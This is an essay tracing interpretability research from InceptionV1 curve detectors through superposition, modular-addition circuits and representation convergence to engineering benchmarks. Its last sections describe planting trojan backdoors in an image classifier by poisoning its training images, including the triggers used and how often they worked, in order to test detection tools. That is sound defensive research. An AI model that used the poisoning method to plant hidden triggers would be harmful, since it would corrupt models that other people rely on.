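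Rebuilding a mechanism by hand is a demanding test of an explanation, since nobody could work out the individual weights from a vague account of how the network detects curves. A different algorithm could still respond to simple drawings in the same way, but reading the original weights makes that less likely here. Olah told 80,000 Hours that a researcher can also replace part of the original network with its hand-written imitation and compare the two more strictly on real photographs. He compared understanding the circuit to understanding one small organelle in a cell. It was probably the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood, but the largest language models of the time had hundreds of billions of parameters, several million times as many.

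### The demand for falsifiable hypotheses

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos of Facebook AI Research thought that much of the field had not adequately supported its conclusions. They published the paper in October 2020, three months before the hand-written curve detectors appeared. They accepted intuition as a starting point, but argued that attractive pictures made researchers feel they understood a network whether or not the pictures represented it accurately. They listed *Zoom In* among the works that based claims about networks on visualization and the qualitative properties of single neurons.

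Their cautionary example was the saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and found that several saliency methods produced nearly the same maps as before. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-finding program, and people found them convincing because people notice edges too. Other researchers exposed a further failure through user studies, a kind of test that *Zoom In* had set aside. They found that saliency maps did little or nothing to help volunteers predict a network's answers.

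Leavitt and Morcos also warned against images optimised to activate single neurons, using Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to random static. The most probable image under a model of static is plain grey, since each pixel is most likely to be near its average, so an optimiser might return a grey square. Real static almost never looks like that. If each of an image's d pixels is drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the image's distance from the all-average image is almost always close to √d, or about 100 for 10,000 pixels.

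They also had experimental reasons to doubt single neurons. Several studies had switched off neurons that responded strongly to one class of images, such as one breed of dog, and found them no more important to the network's accuracy than neurons with no obvious preference. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on such preferences, and the networks did just as well, sometimes better. This is limited evidence against curve detectors, though, because curves occur in clocks, plates and wheels, so a curve detector probably has little preference among classes.

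To show what they wanted instead, they improved a hypothesis in stages. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" is too vague to refute (a DNN is a deep neural network). The prediction that such neurons exist can be refuted, but finding them would not show that the network needs them. A better hypothesis predicts that accuracy will fall when a researcher removes these neurons. The strongest version is about a particular feature, and their example was curves. Removing curve neurons should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, by an amount that depends on how selective the neurons are. The alternative hypothesis is that the network represents curves as a pattern across many neurons, in which case removing the pattern should reduce accuracy more than removing the single neurons.

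The curve studies meet much of this standard. They include measurements, blind labels and a rebuilt mechanism that could easily have failed. They are weaker on whether the network needs the curve detectors. *Zoom In* lists seven arguments for curve detectors, and six of them concern what makes the neurons fire or how the network builds them. The other is that later neurons for circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors, but this does not measure how much the network's accuracy depends on them.

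The rival hypothesis has since gained ground. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes further curve detectors that sparse autoencoders found in the same network, many of them at angles the known neurons had missed. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, with Cammarata among the co-authors, went further. They used a method that looks for small groups of directions instead of single ones, and found one group that responds to curves at every angle. As a curve turns through the full circle, the activations in this group trace a closed loop m(θ), which they decomposed into waves:

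m(θ) = Σ [a(k) cos(kθ) + b(k) sin(kθ)], for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The angle of the curve is θ, and each k is a wave that repeats k times in a full turn. The waves for k = 1, 2 and 3 accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. Enough waves can fit any loop, but comparison with a random baseline showed that the result was far from random. The wave for k = 2 has the same value when a curve is rotated by 180 degrees, which would explain why some of InceptionV1's curve neurons respond alike to both orientations.

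On this account, the ten neurons do respond to curves as Cammarata's group measured, but each one covers only a slice of a continuous object. That counts against the claim in *Zoom In* that single directions are the fundamental unit. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that mechanistic work meets the standard of Leavitt and Morcos better than other interpretability research, but mostly offers hypotheses that are only weakly or moderately falsifiable. The paper calls for a stable causal unit, among other things. For curves in InceptionV1, the proposed unit has changed in six years from a neuron to a sparse autoencoder's feature to a loop.

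### What biology suggested looking for

During the curve work, the group also borrowed ideas from biology. Olah (2021) collected them in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, which he called a rough note and warned readers to take with a big grain of salt. He wrote that analogies with physics encourage researchers to zoom out to the big picture, while analogies with biology draw attention to details and internal structure. He thought the physics analogies were stronger.

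The broadest of them treats interpretability as anatomy. It likens a trained network to an alien organism, and researchers to the first people to dissect animals. This suggested cataloguing whatever they found, then comparing networks with one another and with themselves at earlier stages of training. However, early anatomists could see a heart before they knew what it did, whereas a network's features have no visible outline. Researchers have to decide what counts as a part before they can describe it, and that decision can change, as it did for curve detectors.

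Olah also looked for structures larger than a circuit. The weights in the later layers of image networks form distinctive patterns, which he compared to tissues, and he imagined a kind of histology of networks based on them. Some components specialise in particular tasks, as brain regions do. In InceptionV1, for example, one branch of layer 4a deals largely with three-dimensional shapes. But engineers designed the network's branches, and training only determined what each branch would do. Olah similarly noted that evolution discovered body symmetry, whereas people usually design the repeated weights of an image network.

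The idea of circuit motifs came from systems biology. Genes switch one another on and off in networks, and biologists simplify these networks by looking for small, recurring wiring patterns. Equivariance is one such motif, and it simplified the curve circuit enough to make motifs the most productive of the analogies. Olah noticed that the dog-head circuit resembles a genetic toggle switch, in which two genes suppress each other. The match is inexact because genes act on each other in a loop over time, while information passes through each layer of InceptionV1 once. Biologists' standard methods for finding motifs also assume that most possible connections are absent. They don't carry over directly to neural networks, where nearly every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next.

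Olah compared neurons that have several unrelated meanings to pleiotropy, in which one gene has several unrelated effects. He drew no particular lesson from the comparison, though one could ask geneticists how they deal with the problem. There was already a more specific, geometric explanation, superposition. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore represent extra features with a little interference between them.

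Olah also compared universality to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at the same solution, as bats and dolphins did with echolocation. This suggested looking for the same features in networks with different designs and training data. Olah reported that the early layers of networks trained on objects and on places share many features, while the later layers differ more. He thought the comparison was imperfect, because the famous cases of convergent evolution concern abilities, and it is unsurprising that two image networks can both recognise dogs. Universality is a claim about internal parts, so a better parallel would be two species that evolved the same chemical or, for circuits, the same mutation. Researchers later tested the claim by measuring many networks at once, with methods closer to physics than to anatomy.

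## 2022 to 2026: general laws of how networks represent things

In 2020 the evidence for universality came from similar detectors that Olah's group had seen in a handful of image networks. Checking many more networks by hand would have been slow, since studying ten curve detectors had taken months. From 2022, researchers including Olah also tried an approach more familiar in physics. They solved a very small network completely, looked for regularities in the solution, and checked whether large networks had them too.

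The essay *Interpretability through two lenses* expresses the hope behind this work of finding simple laws for language models, like those physicists have for gases. A reader commented that such laws would be too coarse for safety work, because a quantity averaged over millions of parameters won't reveal whether a one-sentence rhyme can get past a model's safeguards. The reader also complained that the essay left out phase transitions, the sudden changes of state that are central to modern physics. Phase transitions were among the first things researchers found in their small networks.

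### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition was still a conjecture when Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks in which they could watch it happen. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so they made up their own. Each input is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and each number is the strength of one imaginary feature, such as a floppy ear. It is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

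h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

W is a grid of weights with one column for each feature, and the column is the direction in which the network stores that feature. Wᵀ is the same grid turned on its side, which reads the features back out, and b is a list of constants. Training lowers the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over features and examples. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which the researchers choose.

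Without the max step, such a network does best by keeping the m most important features and ignoring the rest. With the max step, the result depends on how rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network used one dimension for each of the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

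A smaller case, which can be worked out by hand, shows why rarity matters. Suppose features A and B must share one dimension. Each is active with probability p and, when active, takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A has importance 1 and B has importance r ≤ 1.

The network could keep A and ignore B. It then reproduces A perfectly and always outputs B's average, p/2. The average of B² is p/3, so the expected loss is:

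cost of keeping only A = r(p/3 − p²/4)

Or the network could store both in opposite directions, so that h = A − B. It reads A as max(0, A − B) and B as max(0, B − A). If only one feature is active, both readings are exact, because the max step turns the unwanted negative number into zero. If both are active, the readings collide. For example, when A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the network reads 0.7 and 0, so each reading is wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so:

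cost of storing both = (1 + r)p²/6

The two costs are equal at

p = 4r/(2 + 5r)

which is 0.57 when the features are equally important (r = 1) and 0.16 when B matters a tenth as much (r = 0.1). Below that value of p, storing both is cheaper. As the features become rarer, the cost of ignoring B falls roughly in proportion to p, but the cost of collisions falls with p². At p = 0.1 and r = 1, ignoring B costs about nine times as much as storing both. A trained network can also adjust b and the lengths of its directions, which moves the boundary.

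Elhage and colleagues compared a calculation of this kind with trained networks, training ten for each combination of rarity and importance. In both, sharp borders separated the combinations where the network ignored the extra feature, stored it in superposition or gave it its own dimension. In the calculation, the best arrangement changes abruptly where the loss curves cross, which physicists would call a first-order phase change.

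They then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured how much of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network stores the feature, and the denominator adds up how much every feature, including i itself, overlaps with that direction. A feature with its own dimension scores 1. A feature in an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and one at a corner of a pentagon scores 2/5. The scores clustered at a few fractions that matched geometric shapes, including 3/4 for a tetrahedron and 2/3 for a triangle. Several of the shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons on a sphere would arrange themselves to be as far apart as possible.

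Elhage and colleagues thought some of this looked "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly peculiar to their toy model. But the model gave interpretability researchers a system in which they could calculate when a network would change how it stores features. Other theorists have continued to map the model's behavior. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a phase in which the network drops some features completely and packs the others into overlapping directions, even though all the features are equally important.

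### Superposition in large models

The toy calculation is hard to check in a language model because the model's true features are unknown. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) studied how superposition affects a network's vulnerability to small, deliberately misleading changes in its input. The experiment used a toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, which made it possible to measure the amount of superposition exactly and control it by making the features rarer. Taking the same measurement in a real model would require a list of the features it has learned.

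Neurons that respond to several features don't prove superposition either. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores two features at right angles, one per neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the features still don't overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by directions instead of neurons. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder, a rule for reading features from activations, recovers each one to a stated accuracy.

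How many features a layer can hold depends on the decoder. In the example above, with two rare features in one dimension, a decoder with the max step recovers almost everything as the features become rarer, while any purely linear decoder leaves at least half of the variation in each feature unexplained. For larger numbers of features, Shi and colleagues report that a linear decoder able to handle every combination needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation can work with a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number. So a claim that a layer holds a million features is incomplete without a description of the decoder.

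The toy model also assumed that features occur independently, but in language many occur together, such as words about cooking or the names of months. Elhage and colleagues had expected correlations to distort the model's tidy shapes. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that in small networks trained on correlated features, those that are often active together get overlapping directions, so activating one raises the reading for the other. This interference often improves the reconstruction, because the other feature is likely to be present. The networks developed clusters of related meanings and circular arrangements like those in real language models. The 2022 account, which emphasises minimising interference, doesn't explain these structures.

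*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea that this overlap is meaningful to Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who pointed out in 1986 that overlapping representations let a network generalise automatically from one thing to similar things. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) concludes from the same idea that if five features form one geometric arrangement, a method that returns five separate directions loses the information about how they are related. Fel and colleagues found such an arrangement in InceptionV1, whose responses to curves form a loop.

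The evidence from large models therefore supports the toy model's trade-off better than it supports the particular shapes. Overlap also complicates the study of circuits, because some weights between features may be only a side effect of superposition. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider these weights a central obstacle to moving from explaining single answers to describing a whole model.

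### Addition on a circle

In a second line of work, researchers studied whether different networks learn the same algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the sum's remainder after division by 113. For example, 60 + 70 = 130, which leaves 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer almost all the unseen pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

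Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle and adds angles, as the hour hand of a clock does. If the 113 numbers are spaced evenly, 60 is at 191 degrees and 70 is at 223 degrees. Together they make 414 degrees, or 54 degrees after a full turn, which is the position of 17. The network does this with trigonometric identities, and its score for each candidate answer c is close to:

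score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here k is the number of steps around the circle from one number to the next, and αₖ is a weight. Each cosine is largest when c is the correct answer. The network in the main experiment used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one value, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. For k = 14, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. For k = 35, the same candidate scores −0.99, so adding the two cosines rules it out.

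The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Replacing the scores with the formula cut the loss on unseen pairs by about 80%. Deleting the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, and deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. These tests are unusually strong because a formula with only a few free numbers could easily have failed them.

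The formula also let them watch the algorithm develop. They measured the loss with only the five key frequencies kept, and again with only those five deleted. Both measures changed smoothly before the jump. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the circular mechanism alongside them over thousands of steps. The jump came last, when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised part.

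### What recurs and what varies

Addition modulo 113 is an example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of actions in which doing one action after another always gives an action in the same set. The rotations of a polygon form a group, and so do the shuffles of five cards. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on seven groups to see whether they would find the same kind of solution. The networks learned to turn each action a into a matrix ρ(a), a grid of numbers, chosen so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining actions:

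ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

To score a candidate answer c, the network multiplies this product by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal entries. The total is largest when c is correct. If the group is addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations and the method becomes the clock.

Every network that Chughtai and colleagues examined used this method, whether or not it was a transformer. But most groups have several suitable sets of matrices, and which ones a network learned depended on its random starting values. In 50 training runs on the shuffles of five cards, networks usually learned two sets and sometimes more, and one possible set never appeared. The researchers had expected networks to tend to learn the simplest sets, which was only loosely true.

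Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the evidence favours weak universality, in which networks share general principles, over strong universality, in which they learn the same features and circuits. If so, studying one network would not show which circuits another contains, but it could still show which circuits are possible. They thought that something like the periodic table imagined in *Zoom In* might exist as a list of these possible circuits.

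Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then found that even the algorithm could vary. They trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59. The one with normal attention learned the clock. In the other, they held attention constant, which made it harder to multiply two numbers together, as the clock requires. This network found the midpoint between the two inputs' points on the circle and read the answer from the midpoint's direction, as if deciding which slice of a pizza it lay in.

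Unlike the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm should be less certain when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because the midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the network with constant attention. When they kept only one of its circles, it answered 32.8% of the questions correctly. With three circles it answered 91.4%, because one circle can distinguish pairs that another can't. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output scores of each isolated circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. As they changed the strength of attention and the width of the network, it switched sharply from one algorithm to the other, and some networks learned more complicated,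 non-circular solutions.

Later work has made the two algorithms look more alike. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. Each circle narrows down the answer, and the circles together determine it. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) shows that the pizza algorithm's disc is a flattened projection of a doughnut-shaped surface that other networks use, and concludes that universality probably holds for modular addition.

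Multiplication modulo a prime number seemed for a while to be another exception, because the networks' weights contained every frequency instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the method of analysis, much as the globules that Milne-Edwards saw in every tissue came from his microscope. Every number except zero is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, the weights contained only a few frequencies and the clock appeared.

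The value of such a unification depends on how much detail it discards. Any two networks that give the same answers use the same algorithm if the description is coarse enough. The clock and the pizza share an abstract description, but predicting which questions a damaged pizza network will get wrong requires the more detailed one. The abstract description may be enough for a physicist looking for general laws, but someone repairing a particular network would need the detailed one.

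### Do large models converge?

Nobody can check by hand whether two large models use the same circuits. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) instead compared which inputs each model represents as similar, which is easier to measure. They proposed that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's ideal forms, of which the things we see are only shadows.

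Their main measure compares neighbours. They gave a vision model 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave a language model the captions. For each picture they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption the ten closest captions:

alignment = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of neighbours of item i in the two models, and k is 10. If two of a lighthouse's ten neighbours are the same in both models, the lighthouse contributes 0.2. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that better language models matched vision models more closely, although neither kind was trained on the other's data. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were also more similar to each other.

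They suggested three causes. Few representations work for many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. Certain training methods then produce representations in which the similarity of two observations is:

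similarity(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

P(a, b) is how often a and b occur close together. These frequencies depend on the events themselves, so they are the same in pictures and in text. In a test with colours, the arrangement derived from neighbouring pixels in photographs was roughly the one that models had learned from text, and both resembled human perception.

Real pictures and captions don't correspond so exactly. For example, Huh and colleagues noted that no image can easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their highest alignment score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

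Two years later, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with a model's size even when the representations being compared are unrelated. Many measures give unrelated data a positive score that grows with the number of dimensions. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to score high by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues created a control, like a microscopist's blank sample, by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They counted only the similarity above a threshold that about 5% of shuffled results would exceed.

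Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One widely used measure, centred kernel alignment, compares all the similarities between items at once. The correction reduced the correlation between its scores and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry or even on the distances between neighbours. They named this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student.

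Koepke, Zverev and colleagues also doubted the neighbour measure in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). With only 1,024 pictures, an item and its nearest neighbour may have little in common, and two models can agree because the collection contains no better match. In a larger collection, the vision model might match a car with another car seen from the same angle, while the language model might match its caption with one about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues searched among 15 million items, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind stayed much more consistent as the collection grew.

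A score of 0.008 is still about 800 times the score expected by chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale, and that the agreement they found was about broad categories. Consistent with this, the score held steady when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection. They also found that the link between a language model's strength and its alignment was weaker for recent models.

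*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues mixed up two questions, because their global measures compared distances and their local measure did not. The paper introduces a global measure that doesn't compare distances either. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each model, then counts how many links two models have in common. After the same correction, this agreement still increased with capability, but it weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match. On this evidence, models come to agree about which things are related, both nearby and across the whole collection, and much less about how far apart things are.

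Better captions restored some of the original trend. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compared 21 language models with a vision model. The correlation between alignment and performance on a knowledge test was 0.46 with short Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 with the detailed descriptions cut to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the text seems to matter more than its quantity. Alignment did not correlate significantly with performance in mathematics. The best alignment scores between vision and language models were a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But these tests also used collections of 1,024 items, so they don't answer Koepke's objection about scale.

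Other results suggest that convergence depends on training method as well as scale. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies models that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. It proves that two such models reach the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data show the same world and pair up the same states of it. Language models, which learn to predict the next token, align with vision less efficiently. A text model trained to predict representations, with 109 million parameters, aligned with vision better than language models 660 times its size.

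If representations converged, researchers could match pictures to text without examples of matching pairs. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, tried this on five datasets. It worked on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, and failed on the other four, which included environmental sounds, chest X-rays and CT scans. The medical images shared only a small part of their variation with the text, and the method needed matching pairs to find that part.

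*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures can't establish what a representation is about. Suppose a model has the same internal state for cats and for foxes seen at dusk. That state could stand for cats, with occasional mistakes, or for anything that is either a cat or a fox at dusk. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Even if two models treat exactly the same pictures as alike, the question remains open, because both may have picked up the same accidental correlation. The paper suggests looking at how a model uses its representations in a task.

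*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes an experiment closer to that standard. For every word, the researchers found the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, and they did the same for each class of object in an image classifier. They then fitted a rotation that aligned two models' directions for some of the words, and it also approximately aligned words and classes not used in the fitting. When they rotated a word's direction into the text input of an image generator, the object in the generated picture changed.

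## 2022 to 2023: the engineers' demand for useful tools

While some researchers looked for general laws in small networks, others asked how the results could be used. By early 2023 one database listed 5,199 papers on interpretability, yet engineers who built and tested neural networks rarely used the field's tools. Some interpretability researchers concluded that their colleagues were judging interpretability work by the wrong standard. In their view, a tool is good if it helps find, fix or prevent faults in a network.

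### Three hundred papers, few tools

In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works on the insides of neural networks and called the field largely unproductive. They complained that researchers kept mistaking hypotheses for conclusions. For example, a researcher might decide from a feature visualization that a neuron detects dogs. This is only a guess, but it becomes more credible if the neuron fires more for photographs with dogs than for photographs without them. Räuker and colleagues valued that kind of test but wanted researchers to also use their findings, such as by designing an image that fools the network or editing the network so that its behavior changes in a predicted way.

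The demand for useful tools goes further than Leavitt and Morcos's demand, two years earlier, for claims that an experiment could refute. A claim can pass such a test and still not help anyone repair a network.

Engineers usually evaluate a network on a test set, a collection of examples with known answers, which can reveal only the failures that those examples provoke. Looking inside the network might expose faults that nobody had thought to test for. In their survey, Räuker and colleagues considered this a unique advantage of interpretability, so they wanted to measure whether its tools found such faults.

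They therefore wanted benchmarks, which *Zoom In* had declined to use as its main standard. The survey's example was ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in competitions between image networks during the 2010s. The survey proposed that researchers plant known flaws in a network and score each tool by how well it helps people find them.

### The engineer who never opens the network

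Stephen Casper, an MIT doctoral student who co-wrote the survey, developed the argument in twelve blog posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (Casper, 2023). In the first, he called AI safety "an engineering problem at its core" and asked why a field with that purpose had produced so little that worked in practice.

The second post, *EIS II*, contains a parable about a real fault. In 2015 users discovered that a Google image service often labelled Black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers who try to fix it. Alice, an expert in mechanistic interpretability, finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and publishes five kinds of evidence for her account. When another researcher edits the network as her account suggests, it starts labelling gorillas as humans. Bob knows nothing about neural networks. He looks through the training photographs,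 notices that very few show Black people, and suggests adding more that do and retraining, which mostly solves the problem.

Casper argues that an engineer should judge all methods for a job by the same standard, however clever some of them are. "The training data have this bias, so the model probably does too" and "these neurons form a circuit that does this" are both potentially useful statements about a model. He drew on Maya Krishnan, who argued in 2020 that people usually want interpretability as a means to some other goal, and that if they treat it as the goal itself, they overlook other ways of reaching the one they care about.

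The parable illustrates this view but is weak evidence for it, because Casper decided how both repairs would turn out. A reader pointed out that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop the service from labelling anything as a gorilla. Bob also knew what to look for, because users had already reported the fault. Looking through the data is harder without that knowledge, and it can't show how a network will react to something absent from the data.

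### Planting faults on purpose

Casper and his collaborators designed a test for that harder case. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, took ResNet-50, a standard image network, and planted trojans in it. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. The researchers continued the network's training for two more passes through ImageNet, after tampering with a few of the images. For example, they pasted a smiley face into one photograph in 3,000 and labelled those photographs "bullfrog". They planted twelve trojans, four of each kind:

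| Kind of trigger | What the network sees | Example | How often the four triggers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted somewhere in the photograph | A smiley face produces the answer "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style | The whole photograph redrawn in another texture | Elephant skin produces "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature | An object that happens to be in the photograph | A fork produces "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

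Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any photograph, while each of the others worked on only one class. For example, a strawberry made the network label a red wolf as a goose but didn't change its labels for other animals. The researchers included the single-class trojans because real failures often come from unusual combinations. The tampering lowered the network's accuracy on normal photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

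The researchers first tested 16 methods of making saliency maps, the heatmaps that Leavitt and Morcos had used as their cautionary example. To make the test easy, they gave each method photographs that already contained a patch trigger. They calculated the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each heatmap and the true position of the patch. A heatmap that lit up exactly the patch would score 1, and one unrelated to it would score about 0. For comparison they used a simple program that marks edges in the image without using the network. Most of the methods struggled to beat it, and only one, called occlusion, did so consistently. Occlusion covers parts of the image in turn and measures how the network's output changes.

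The main experiment used nine feature synthesis methods to look for triggers without any photographs that contained them. These methods construct images that push the classifier towards a chosen answer. Seven came from earlier work, including four versions of feature visualization, and the researchers developed the other two. One of the best methods adjusts the activations of an image-generating network until the resulting patch, pasted into many different photographs, makes the classifier give the chosen wrong answer.

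The researchers then showed the images to 1,000 people. Each method had its own group of 100, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine methods together. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so pure guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Participants using the best single method were right 49% of the time. Some of those answers must have been lucky. If a fraction k of people recognised the trigger and the rest guessed evenly, then:

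share of correct answers = k + (1 − k)/8

A score of 49% gives k ≈ 0.42, so under this simple model the best tool revealed the trigger to about two people in five. None of the methods helped people find the style triggers. The group that saw everything did slightly better than the others, but the difference could have been due to chance. Casper and colleagues concluded that engineers need a collection of tools and should stop looking for a single best one.

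Feature visualization, the technique behind *Zoom In*, was among the better methods when it visualised the output neuron for the wrong answer, but the versions that visualised neurons inside the network did poorly. For these, the researchers picked the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer whose doubled activation most raised the wrong answer's score. They suspected that the network recognised triggers through patterns across many neurons, and that single neurons mostly showed irrelevant features. These results are evidence against inspecting single neurons to find an unknown fault, but they don't contradict the account of how InceptionV1 detects curves.

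### Four secret triggers

The researchers had also planted four trojans whose triggers they kept secret, and they offered $8,000 in prizes in a competition that ran from September 2023 to March 2024. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) reported in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that a team led by Jieun Yun had beaten the record of 49% by improving one of the earlier methods. Five entrants also tried to identify the secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two identified all four, two identified three and one identified only the spoon.

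Angus Nicolson created the method used in one of the two perfect entries and later also tried it on chest X-rays, in *TextCAVs* (2024). The method converts a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activations and measures how strongly that direction affects the score for a chosen answer. The automatic version repeats the measurement on a copy of the network trained without trojans and lists the words that matter only in the tampered one. Yun's team also compared the tampered network with a clean one. The comparison makes sensible use of the available information, but an engineer looking for a natural fault seldom has a copy of the network without it.

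### What finding a planted fault establishes

Planting a fault gives interpretability researchers a known answer to check their tools against, which they usually lack. This is like testing a microscope on a known sample, and in one way it is better than using a network with hand-written rules, because training puts the rule into the weights. If people using a tool choose the fork much more often than chance, the tool has conveyed something true about the network. The pasted patches and redrawn styles also don't occur in ordinary test photographs, so nobody could have found those triggers by looking through the network's mistakes on such photographs. The natural triggers lack this advantage, because some ordinary ImageNet photographs do contain a fork.

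The test shows much less about how a tool would perform on faults that arise on their own. Casper and colleagues warned that trojans tend to create unusually strong links between trigger and answer, which may make them much easier to find. The participants also had eight options to choose from, and the tools were given the wrong answer that the trigger produced. An engineer with an unfamiliar network would first have to suspect that something was wrong with the cicada class, out of a thousand classes, before looking for the fork that triggers it.

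Planted faults may also be harder to find than natural ones in some respects, because they are often more arbitrary. The researchers chose the wrong answers at random, so the trojans connect things as unrelated as forks and cicadas. The same paper describes a search for natural mistakes in another image network. The method, called SNAFUE, looks through about 265,000 ordinary pictures for ones that fool the network when pasted into a photograph. The researchers found that adding a cat could make the network classify an envelope as a carton, and that adding a young child could make it classify a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. When they looked for confusions between similar classes, 6.9% of the pictures that SNAFUE selected fooled the network on at least half of the photographs. When they tried to make the network classify clothing as traffic-related objects, only one picture in 1,000 did so.

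SNAFUE also found working pictures for all nine attacks of this kind that the researchers knew from earlier studies of ImageNet networks. In the competition, however, it found only the spoon trigger. Tools may therefore rank differently on planted triggers than on natural faults.

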